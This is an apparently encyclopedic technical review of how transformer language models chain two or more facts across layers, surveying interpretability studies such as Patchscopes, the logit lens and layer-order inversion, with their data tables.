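# Sequential concept composition in transformers: from an intermediate concept to a specific answer across layers

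## What the claim says, and how a transformer computes

Sequential concept composition is an account of how a large language model answers a question that requires chaining two facts. For example, a capable model continues the prompt "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," with "Ottawa". Each pair is a city followed by its country's capital, but neither the countries nor the rule appears in the prompt. On this account, the model first forms an internal representation of Canada, then uses it deeper in the network to arrive at Ottawa.

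If x is Oshawa, r₁ is "belongs to the country of" and r₂ is "has as its capital", then r₁(x) is Canada and the answer, r₂(r₁(x)), is Ottawa. Canada is the intermediate concept, the unstated item that links the question to the answer. Many papers call it the bridge entity. A question with this structure is a two-hop query. Two-hop queries can also be written as ordinary sentences. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate concept is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. That sentence states both relations, whereas the list of cities requires the model to infer them from the examples with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

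The Oshawa example and the wording come from Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models, mainly the 27-billion-parameter model, by swapping the outputs of internal components between prompts. They described the result as "concept composition", in which the model infers an abstract Canada concept and then, at deeper layers, narrows it to one trait, the capital.

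### How a transformer produces an answer

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies a position, and the model gives each position a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer after another. For position i and layer ℓ, the update is

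x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m that of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Because a layer only ever adds, the vector at each position works as a running total, the residual stream. Its value at one position and one layer is a hidden state.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, and adds a transformed version to the current position. A mask sets the weight of every later position to zero. The MLP works on one position at a time. One matrix tests the vector for patterns, a nonlinear function determines which patterns count as present, and a second matrix produces an output for each of those. An MLP is therefore well suited to act as a lookup table, with "Canada, capital" as the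 pattern and "Ottawa" as the output.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an output matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The computation from input to logits is called a forward pass. To generate longer text, the model appends a token chosen using these probabilities to its input and runs again.

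The Oshawa prompt doesn't include the facts that Oshawa is in Canada and that Ottawa is Canada's capital. The model learned both during training, and they are stored somewhere in its weights. Researchers had found out a good deal about how models recall single facts like these before they studied how models chain them together.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found that early MLPs first add many attributes associated with Beats Music to the hidden state of the subject's last token. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the final position. Finally, attention heads at that position in the upper layers extract the answer, Apple, from the subject's hidden state. Switching off a run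 of early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced the share of subject-related words in the subject's hidden state by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30%. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

A second precursor comes even closer to the sequential account. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to hidden states before the last layer. On a question about the capital of Poland, the top prediction was at first "Poland". About two thirds of the way through the layers, an MLP update abruptly changed it to "Warsaw". Adding the same update to a nonsense prompt that had brought "China" to the top promoted "Beijing". Across countries,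 the update raised the right capital from about tenth place to third on average, and to first place in 21% of cases. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) reports that this kind of arithmetic works only within the part of a hidden state that carries meaning, as opposed to spelling and other surface features.

Poland appeared in the prompt, but the country in a two-hop query does not. The sequential account adds the claim that an earlier lookup supplies it.

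Where models store facts varies more than the early work suggested. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that GPT-type models stored factual associations largely in early MLPs, while models based on Alibaba's Qwen relied more on attention. The argument about depth that follows assumes only that a fact is stored at some layer, regardless of which component stores it.

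### Why depth matters

Within one forward pass, information moves only to deeper layers and later positions. For example, a hidden state at layer 20 depends on the layer 19 hidden states at its own position and earlier ones. If a model answers the Oshawa prompt with two lookups, and the second needs the result of the first, then the second must happen at a deeper layer. This directly implies staging, the claim that the intermediate concept appears at shallower layers than the answer.

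Biran and colleagues inferred that the fact needed for the second lookup must be available at those deeper layers. In the prompt "The capital of Canada is", the word Canada is present from the start, so a shallow layer can do the lookup. For the Oshawa prompt, the model may not represent Canada until the middle layers, which is too late for a shallow layer that links Canada to Ottawa to help. A model can therefore answer correctly when tested on each fact separately and still fail to chain them.

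*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives two explicit designs for answering chains of k hops over N subjects and R relations, both with k layers. In the first, subject vectors are small, and each layer performs one hop using an MLP wide enough to hold a table of all N × R facts. The second stores the answers to every possible chain in the subject's vector before the first layer runs, and the layers only discard the branches irrelevant to the question. This design needs no table, but the vector grows with R to the power k. With 50 relations, each subject would carry 2,500 answers for two hops and 125,000 for three, so precomputing answers is practical only for short chains over few relations. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that this trade-off between MLP width and vector size is close to unavoidable.

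*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer with H heads, vectors of d numbers and p bits per number cannot reliably compose two functions on n items if H(d + 1)p is less than n log n. Within one layer, the positions that hold the outer function must send their information before they can receive the inner function's result. They therefore can't pick out the relevant entry and would have to send nearly the whole table. With 32 heads, 4,096 numbers and 16 bits, the limit applies only above roughly 124,000 items, far more than the world's 200 or so countries. The theorem also concerns functions spelled out in the prompt, not facts stored in the weights. It supports the idea that composition takes depth, but does not rule out a one-layer solution for capitals.

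In longer chains, the number of layers can grow more slowly than the number of hops. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a construction that composes k functions in log₂ k + 1 layers by joining neighbouring hops into pairs, then pairs into fours, so eight hops take four layers. The intermediate items in such a network would not appear one after another along the chain, so the claim of strict ordering is most secure for exactly two hops.

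All of this holds for a single forward pass. If the model writes "Canada" out as a token, the word becomes input to the first layer, and the second lookup can use every layer. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that one layer is then enough for chains of any length, provided the vectors grow slightly with the number of hops. But a written token carries much less information than a hidden state. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 15 bits for a token and some 41,000 for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers.

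The depth argument establishes only where a second lookup must occur if there is one. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model performs two lookups at all.

### Four claims in one

The sequential account bundles together four statements, and each can be true or false on its own.

1. The model represents the intermediate concept: some pattern in the hidden states that lead to "Ottawa" stands for Canada.
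2. The representation is the same whatever the source and answer types. Oshawa, a Canadian university and Niagara Falls all lead to one Canada pattern, and that pattern serves questions about capitals and about calling codes.
3. The model uses the representation. If an experimenter exchanges the Canada pattern for the France pattern, the answer becomes Paris.
4. The model computes the intermediate concept before the answer, at shallower layers.

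Composition needs fewer links than direct association because different question types share a representation of the intermediate concept. With 400 cities, 400 universities and 400 landmarks across 40 countries, roughly the scale of Hong and colleagues' puzzles, a model needs 2,400 direct links to answer questions about the capital and calling code of each place's country. If it goes through the country, it needs 1,200 links from places to countries and 80 from countries to answers. A third kind of answer, such as the currency, would need another 1,200 direct links but only 40 through the country. This saving depends on every route to Canada ending in the same representation, since otherwise the model would have to learn the second step separately for each route. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this requirement concept invariance in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*.

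Finding a representation of Canada, however, is weaker evidence than it seems that the model uses Canada to reach Ottawa. If Geva and colleagues are right about single facts, early layers add a subject's associations to its representation before any of them are needed. We would then expect to find Canada at the word Oshawa even in a sentence about car factories. A model could represent Canada in the Oshawa puzzle for the same reason and reach Ottawa without using it.

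### Two other routes to Ottawa

One such route is a shortcut, a direct association from source to answer that skips the intermediate concept. Oshawa and Ottawa are both in Ontario and must often appear in the same documents, so training could have linked the two names without going through Canada. Biran and colleagues describe this as treating the two-hop query as a single relation. They tried to exclude such cases by dropping questions that the model still answers correctly from a truncated prompt, such as "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of Imagine is". This screen catches crude shortcuts but cannot catch a model that has memorised the full combination of source and relations. The sequential account and the shortcut are also compatible. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) write the chain as g(f(x)) and report signs of both kinds of processing within the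 same models.

On the other rival account, something related to Canada is active but does not come first. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models recall single facts by adding up independent contributions. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads respond to the Colosseum and raise the scores of Italy and Rome. Others respond to "country" and raise the scores of Italy and Spain. Italy ends up with the highest score because both groups raise it. Because the contributions are independent, a head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

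If the same idea extends to two-hop questions, the model needs no second lookup. For example, suppose the model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. Champagne might activate a general association with France that adds, say, three points each to France, Paris and Lyon. The question's form might separately add three points to every capital city. Paris would then have six points, and every other answer would have at most three. Both contributions could arrive at the same layer, or in either order. Chughtai and colleagues did not study two-hop queries, so this extension is a hypothesis. But it and the sequential account both predict that France can be read from the hidden states, so finding France there would not distinguish between them.

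The three accounts predict different results when an experimenter replaces one of the model's internal patterns. On the shortcut account, replacing Canada with France should leave the answer as Ottawa. Under parallel addition, replacing the country should change the answer, but replacing the answer's pattern should work about as well at the same layers, since the two patterns share the national component. Only the sequential account predicts a range of layers where replacing the country redirects the answer and replacing the capital does little, because the model has not computed the capital yet. Researchers have since run this comparison on production models.

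### Reading a concept and showing that it is used

A concept is decodable if some method, such as the logit lens or a probe, can recover it from a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) point out in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* that decoding a concept does not establish how later computation uses it. Showing use requires an intervention. The standard intervention is activation patching, in which researchers record an activation while the model processes one prompt, insert it in place of the corresponding activation during another prompt, and see how the output changes.

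A probe can recover information from a model even when deleting that information doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. Probes recovered the nesting depth at each point, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on those versions. When the researchers blocked the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on distant pairs dropped by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when they blocked a random link. However, more targeted interventions suggested that the depth signal helps to steer attention. Deleting information can fail to show that a model uses it, particularly where the model has a second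 copy.

A hidden state can also affect the answer when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such states in the middle layers of image models that count objects. Patching them flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the states at the objects' positions, but patching those states no longer changed the answer. So Canada may play a part even if a probe can't read it from a hidden state, and the layer where a probe reads it best may not be the one where it affects the answer.

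## Reading the intermediate concept during two-hop queries

Researchers first looked for the intermediate concept by translating hidden states into words, mainly with the logit lens and a newer method called Patchscopes. The two can give different results for the same hidden state, so the layer where the intermediate concept seems to appear can depend on the method.

### Two ways to turn a hidden state into words

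The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output step to a hidden state from the middle of the network. To look for Stevie Wonder in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a researcher takes the hidden state at the end of "Superstition" and checks the probability the lens gives the token "Stevie".

The logit lens reads only single tokens, so "Stevie" could equally mean Stevie Nicks. It also assumes that every layer encodes concepts in the format the output step uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the format drifts from layer to layer, and that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that brings the reading closer to the model's final prediction. But that prediction is the next word of the text, which in a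 two-hop query isn't the intermediate concept.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, had the model do the translation itself. For a two-hop query, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on the query, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and record the hidden state at one position and layer.
2. Run the model on a second prompt that ends in a placeholder, "x". One such prompt describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in a sentence each, then leaves x for the model to describe.
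3. At some layer of this second run, replace the placeholder's hidden state with the recorded one.
4. Let the model continue and read the text. If it describes John Lennon, the recorded state counts as encoding John Lennon.

The second run contains nothing of the original query except the recorded vector. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector goes in at the last layer, where only the output step remains. If the vector goes in at a shallower layer, the model can process it further before producing output, which makes Patchscopes better at reading shallow states. Ghandeharioun and colleagues traced the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" through Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model. States from layers 1 and 2 led to a description of a country in the United Kingdom, layer 4 to a royal title, and layer 6 to Diana herself.

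The extra processing is also the method's main weakness, because the layers after the insertion can add information that the recorded state did not hold, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn. In one of their tests, a Patchscope recovered a country's currency from the country's hidden state 51% of the time, against 18% for a probe. The state may already have encoded the currency, or the model may have retrieved it after receiving the country. Likewise, a Patchscope could produce "John Lennon" from a hidden state that encodes only the song "Imagine".

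The model's own associations can also override the inserted state. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the state of "broccoli" from a sentence about purple broccoli, inserted it at x, and asked the model whether x was green or purple. The model answered green. Across four models, such associations lowered the share of faithful readings by about 19% on average. In a two-hop query, the correct intermediate concept is often also the strongest association, so the same bias would tend to produce false successes. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, in tests on Llama 3 and Ministral models, Patchscopes did no better than a baseline without access to the hidden state.

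### The first large test

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (February 2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues applied the logit lens to Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer".

For the first hop, they measured the probability of the first token of the intermediate concept's name at the end of its description. They then changed the description so that it no longer pointed to that concept, for example by replacing "the singer of 'Superstition'" with "the singer of 'Thriller'", and checked whether the token ("Stevie" in this case) had been more probable with the original. At the best layer, it was more probable with the original in 71% of cases for the smallest model, 72% for the middle one and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

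A second comparison kept the song but changed the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". This test is more informative because the change should make no difference if the model simply attaches Stevie Wonder to every mention of the song. The original description still scored higher in 63%, 64% and 76% of cases, so the reading depends at least partly on the relation in the prompt.

To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the score for "Stevie" and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer it did so in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, again compared with 50% by chance. Only the first hop became clearer with model size. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded together in at most 46% of cases when the song was changed, compared with 25% by chance.

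These averages combine very different results for different question types. For questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, changing the anthem gave a first-hop figure between 92% and 100% in all three models. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests in more than 64% of cases. But the tests measure only the direction of a change, so a tiny rise in the probability of "Stevie" counts as much as a large one. They provide evidence that the first hop is common, but the second hop is much less certain. They also don't measure how much either hop contributes to the answer.

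*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) gives a clearer result for the first hop on the same kind of prompt. It trains a small add-on that helps a model describe vectors inserted into its own prompt. On 500 prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, the method found the intermediate concept 73.0% of the time at its best layer, compared with 67.0% for the best probe. Because the method has to name the concept outright, 73% is a stronger result than a similar percentage in a comparison where chance gives 50%. In "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Plato becomes detectable only from the word "Republic" onwards.

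### Where each hop becomes readable

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to study where in the network each hop happens. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They removed queries that a model could answer from a shortened prompt such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They also removed those it could answer from "The spouse of the performer is", where guessing a famous name might be enough. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) describes two sources of shortcuts that match these filters: an answer can appear often in the training data with the question's subject, or with its relation.

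Between 70,334 and 74,056 queries remained for each of six models. From these, Biran and colleagues selected queries that the model answered correctly and for which it also gave the right intermediate concept when asked separately. They sampled up to 100 queries for each type of intermediate concept, which left 172 to 656 per model.

Biran and colleagues read hidden states at two positions: the last token of the source, "Imagine", which also ends the first hop, and the last token of the whole prompt, "is", where the model produces its answer. They inserted the hidden state from each layer into every layer of the describing run and sampled three descriptions each time. A layer counted as a success if any description named the right entity. The table shows their results for correctly answered queries, giving the share with at least one successful layer and the mean layer of the first success.

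| Model (number of layers) | Intermediate concept at end of first hop | Intermediate concept at last position | Answer at last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
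| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In all six models, the intermediate concept becomes readable at the end of the first hop before the answer becomes readable at the last position, as staging predicts. In LLaMA 2 13B, this happens on average at layers 7.7 and 16.9 of 40, or about 19% and 42% of the way through the network. The gap is much narrower in LLaMA 3 70B, the largest model, where the means are layers 27.1 and 30.7 of 80, or about 34% and 38%.

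These depths look very different from those found with the logit lens. For LLaMA-2 7B, Yang and colleagues' first-hop signal was strongest in the last of the 32 layers when they changed the song, whereas Patchscopes first succeeded at layer 8.9 on average. Part of the difference is that the first figure marks a peak and the second a first success. The rest probably comes from the format of the hidden states. In LLaMA-2 13B, Biran and colleagues found that late states at the end of the first hop worked almost only when they inserted them after the final layer, which amounts to using the logit lens. Early states worked when the model could process them further. So the intermediate concept seems to be present early in a form that the output step can't decode, and to become decodable only near the end.

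The layer at which the answer appears also depends on the detection method. Biran and colleagues also searched the last position for the first MLP update whose top token was the model's answer. In LLaMA 2 13B, they found one in 68.5% of queries, at layer 33.1 on average, about 16 layers deeper than the first Patchscopes success.

### How information reaches the last position

If the model resolves "the performer of Imagine" at the word "Imagine", information about the result must reach the last position, "is", before the model can answer, and only attention can move it there. Biran and colleagues therefore blocked the last position from attending to the end of the first hop, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. If it didn't, they inferred that those layers carried critical information.

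They report this test together with two others, which check whether the intermediate concept is the top token of an attention or MLP update at the last position, and whether Patchscopes finds it there. At least one of the three tests was positive for 82% of correctly answered queries in LLaMA 2 13B and 90% in LLaMA 3 70B. The first positive result came on average at layer 15.5 of 40 in the 13B model and layer 29.1 of 80 in the 70B model. In all six models, this layer falls after the intermediate concept becomes readable at the first position and before the answer becomes readable at the last.

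This fits a sequence of lookup, transfer and second lookup. But the percentages pool three tests, so they don't show how often blocking alone prevented the correct answer. Blocking also shows only that the model needs information from the word "Imagine", which could be the song, its performer or even the finished answer.

The last two columns of the table are a reason to take the third possibility seriously. In three of the six models (LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models), the answer becomes readable at the last position before the intermediate concept does. The difference is about one layer in the two smaller models and 4.5 layers in LLaMA 3 70B. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same order in Llama 3 8B on different two-hop queries. At the last position, the answer appeared at layer 10.1 on average and the intermediate concept at 11.8.

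The sequential account is consistent with this if the last position never needs to represent John Lennon. By the word "Imagine", the model has already seen "The spouse of the performer of", so it has enough information to complete both lookups there and send only Yoko Ono onward. The table has no column for the answer at the first position, so it doesn't show whether this happens. The evidence for staging is clearer between the two positions than within the last one, but comparing positions mixes the effect of depth with the effect of position in the sentence.

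### Reading hidden states as pictures

*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, November 2026) introduced the V-LENS, which turns hidden states into pictures in models that generate both text and images. It takes a hidden state from a text question, adjusts it for differences in average and spread between layers, and inserts it in place of "thing" in the prompt "a photo of a thing". The model's own image generator then draws the result. Like Patchscopes, the method needs no training.

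They wrote sixteen two-hop questions about concrete objects, such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", where the intermediate concept is an elephant and the answer is Africa. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without naming the object. Three other models judged each drawing, and a reading counted as a success if most judges recognised the object in at least two of three drawings.

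At the last word of the description ("animal" in the elephant question), the pictures showed the intermediate concept in at least two thirds of the questions in all five models:

- BAGEL: 10 of 15
- Show-o2: 10 of 15
- SenseNova-U1: 10 of 14
- HunyuanImage-3.0: 8 of 12
- Liquid: 11 of 13

Braun and colleagues took these counts from one layer per model, which they fixed in advance as the latest layer from which the model could still draw common objects reliably. That layer ranges from layer 6 of 28 in Liquid to the last layer in Show-o2, so the counts provide little evidence about when the concept first forms.

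A harder test shows that the description's last word may explain some of these successes. In "the animal that spins webs", the word "webs" alone suggests a spider. Braun and colleagues therefore wrote 30 pairs of descriptions that end in the same word, such as an animal with a long trunk and a plant with a thick trunk. Show-o2 drew both objects correctly in 8 pairs and HunyuanImage-3.0 in 6, more than chance would predict. SenseNova-U1 did so in 4 pairs and BAGEL in 2, which chance could explain.

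The result most relevant to staging comes from Show-o2, at the token just before the answer. The intermediate concept appeared in none of the 15 questions at layers 20 and 22, 11 at layer 24, 3 at layer 26 and none at layer 27, the last layer. When the object's name appeared in an ordinary sentence, the model could still draw the object from layer 27 in all 15 cases, so the fall to zero isn't a general failure to draw from the last layer.

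The concept therefore appears late at this position and disappears before the model gives its answer, as one would expect if the answer replaces it. However, Braun and colleagues could not see the answer appear in the same way, because answers such as "eight" rarely produce a recognisable picture. The count also fell from 11 of 14 to none when an earlier sentence had already named the object. So the pattern describes how Show-o2 moves from an object to an answer, whether or not it had to infer the object first. Among the other four models, only Liquid showed the object just before the answer, in at most 4 of 13 questions.

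### What readings leave undecided

As with probes, a successful reading does not show that the model uses the concept. Biran and colleagues also looked for the intermediate concept in queries that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own. In LLaMA 2 13B, the concept was readable at the end of the first hop in 48% of these failures, compared with 49% of the successes. In LLaMA 3 8B, the figure was 46% for both. If having John Lennon readable at that point were enough for the model to answer Yoko Ono, the concept should have been readable much more often in the successes. Their explanation is that the concept forms too late, which they tested by moving hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones.

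The right answer was readable at the last position in 33% to 65% of the failures, depending on the model. In some of these cases, the model may have represented the answer without giving it. In others, Patchscopes may have produced the answer, because inserting a late hidden state into an early layer gives the model extra layers to finish the second lookup.

A failed reading is just as hard to interpret, because another tool may find the concept in the same state. Braun and colleagues applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens, which reads a hidden state by its average effect on the words the model may output, to the states they had drawn. At the description's last word, the logit lens and the tuned lens found the object's name among their top ten tokens in at most one question per model, and the J-lens in at most four. The V-LENS had found the object in eight to ten questions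 per model. But at later positions in HunyuanImage-3.0, the logit lens found it in 8 of 12 questions and the V-LENS in 1.

The average layers also call for caution because they exclude every query in which the reading failed. In LLaMA 2 13B, the intermediate concept was readable at the first position in 49% of queries and the answer at the last position in 71%, so both were readable in between 20% and 49% of queries. At the last position, the intermediate concept was readable in 34% of queries, so both could have been readable there in as few as 5%.

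Averages over such different groups can even reverse the order. Suppose that in one query the intermediate concept appears at layer 12 and the answer at layer 14, while in another only the answer is readable, at layer 6. The averages are 12 for the intermediate concept and 10 for the answer, although the intermediate concept came first in the only query where both were readable. This bias can also create an apparent order where none exists.

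Using the first success can also set the first layer too early, because a single accidental match is enough. For LLaMA 2 13B, each layer had about 120 chances to produce the right name, with three descriptions for each of 40 insertion layers. Liu and colleagues caution that Patchscopes output from shallow layers is noisy and can match an entity by accident. A fairer test would compare the two layers within each query and repeat the procedure with unrelated names to measure how often a match occurs by chance.

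## Longer chains, where the answer can be readable first

Two-hop queries are an easy test of the sequential account because they involve only one intermediate concept. If a model worked strictly hop by hop, it would answer a four-hop question by computing three intermediate concepts, each at a deeper layer than the one before, and then the answer. A survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), describes this kind of reasoning as "an orchestrated, layered process" in which different components handle different phases. Liu and colleagues tested longer chains and found cases where the answer was readable at an earlier layer than even the first intermediate concept. They call this layer-order inversion.

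### From two hops to four

Their questions come from MQuAKE, a public dataset that lists every fact in each chain. A four-hop question might be "What is the capital of the country that contains the birthplace of the author of *Pinocchio*?" The intermediate concepts are Carlo Collodi, Florence and Italy, and the answer is Rome.

Liu and colleagues tested two models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and Llama 3 8B (32 layers), and sorted the questions by outcome. "Correct" means the model got the whole question and each fact in it right. "Incorrect" means it got each fact right but the whole question wrong, and "missing" means it got the whole question and at least one fact wrong. Llama 3 had 609 correct two-hop questions, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop. GPT-J had 233, 133 and 42.

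They then applied Patchscopes to the questions the model answered correctly, at two positions: the last token of the subject ("Pinocchio") and the last token of the question. The table gives the mean layer at which each item first became readable, with and without a filter on the descriptions.

| Model and hops | First intermediate concept, at the subject | Answer, at the last position | The same two, filtered |
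|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.91 and 9.52 |
| GPT-J, three | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.41 and 6.54 |
| GPT-J, four | 5.37 | 9.47 | 4.58 and 11.57 |
| Llama 3, two | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 and 11.53 |
| Llama 3, three | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 and 7.44 |
| Llama 3, four | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 and 5.10 |

In five of the six rows, the intermediate concept is readable before the answer, as staging predicts. The exception is Llama 3 on four-hop questions, where the answer is readable 1.4 layers earlier.

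The filter is meant to remove accidental matches from the noisy Patchscopes output of shallow layers. Liu and colleagues measured how similar each description was to the question and discarded the least similar 90%. The gap in Llama 3 shrank to 0.8 layers when they filtered within each question, as in the table, and to 0.2 layers when they filtered across the whole dataset. The inversion remains with both filters, but a difference of 0.2 layers is weak evidence for it.

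The order at the last position alone is more striking. For Llama 3 on four-hop questions, the unfiltered averages are in the exact reverse order of the chain: the answer appears at layer 4.2, the third intermediate concept at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. The measure could account for part of this. The answer is also the item decoded most often with Patchscopes at this position, and the more often an item is decoded, the earlier its first success tends to be.

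These averages cover different sets of questions, as in the two-hop studies. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the two layers within individual questions for Llama 3, using only questions where both the first intermediate concept and the answer were readable.

| Hops | Questions compared | Answer first | Same layer | Intermediate concept first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 258 | 37.2% | 5.4% | 57.4% |
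| Three | 185 | 46.0% | 12.9% | 41.1% |
| Four | 116 | 69.8% | 10.4% | 19.8% |

This is better evidence than the averages. For four hops, the 95% confidence interval for "answer first" runs from 61% to 77%, so a few extreme questions can't explain the result. The answer also came first in more than a third of the individual two-hop questions, so the paper's statement that two-hop queries show no inversion is true of the averages in the first table but not of every question.

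If these readings are accurate, the sequential account has a problem beyond the order of the steps, because a model can't compute Rome from Collodi at a layer where it has not yet represented Collodi. Either the model had already represented Collodi in a form that Patchscopes did not detect, or it produced the early "Rome" without using Collodi.

### Recall and extraction

Liu and colleagues take the second view. They extend Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall to longer chains and propose the following process.

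1. At the subject, shallow MLPs recall many associated items with varying strength. For *Pinocchio*, these might include Collodi, Florence, Italy and Rome. Liu and colleagues call this vertical recall, because it builds up across layers.
2. At later positions, the words so far make some items more probable than others. "Capital" and "Pinocchio" together favour Rome, even if the model has not worked out who wrote the book or where he was born. This is horizontal recall, because it builds up across positions.
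3. In deeper layers, attention at the last position extracts the items that bear on the answer and strengthens them until one dominates.

They express this as a sum over routes. For a question x with n hops and answer eₙ,

P(eₙ | x) ≈ P(hop route | x) × ∏ P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ) + P(direct route | x) × P(eₙ | direct route, x) + other routes

The first term includes a product over all the hops, so it shrinks as the chain gets longer. If each hop succeeded 80% of the time, two hops would both succeed 64% of the time, and four hops would all succeed 41% of the time. The direct route has no such product, so its share of the right answers should grow with chain length. That would explain why inversion becomes more common with more hops.

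Some of the evidence for this account follows the order of the chain. Liu and colleagues compared the MLP inputs at the subject with those from the matching single-fact questions. In shallow layers, the inputs were most like those for early facts in the chain, and with depth they shifted towards those for later facts. With filtering, the items readable at the subject also tended to appear in chain order. Departures from that order are clearest at the end of the question.

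To find out whether the early recall there affects the answer, they ran an intervention with noise:

1. Run the model on the question and record the probability of the right answer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's input vector, and record the activations.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one activation with its noisy counterpart, and measure how far the right answer's probability falls.

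In GPT-J, replacing shallow activations at the last few positions did more damage than replacing those at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing them at the last positions did much less damage than at the subject. Disturbing the output of deep attention layers at the last position also lowered the probability of the right answer, with larger drops in longer chains, which is consistent with the extraction step. Liu and colleagues compare the shallow recall at the end of the question to intuition. It biases the final choice but can't affect earlier positions, because each position attends only to itself and the positions before it.

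The noisy run differs from the normal one only in its subject, so a shallow state at the end of the question can matter in this test only if information from the subject has already reached it. This evidently happens in GPT-J, but the test doesn't show that the information is the answer. It could be Collodi, or Italy, or a general association with Italian things.

Neither model shows both of the signs we would expect if the early readable answer drove the final choice. In Llama 3, the answer becomes readable before the first intermediate concept on average, but the early states at the end of the question have little effect on the answer. In GPT-J, those states have a large effect, but the first intermediate concept still becomes readable before the answer on average. In Llama 3, "Rome" may well be readable at layer 4 and contribute little to the model's final answer.

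The account is also hard to refute by observing order alone. Liu and colleagues treat hop-by-hop processing as the most probable of several routes, so their account fits chains that appear in order as easily as chains that don't. They say chain-of-thought prompting helps because writing down an intermediate concept gives later positions more context for recall, but the sequential account predicts the same benefit.

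### Where an early answer might come from

An answer readable at layer 4 may be a guess. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow the top prediction through the layers of four models. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of final predictions. Almost 80% of these early guesses had changed by the last layer. The pattern persisted when Gupta and colleagues trained a tuned lens with far less weight on frequent tokens, so it probably isn't an artefact of the lens.

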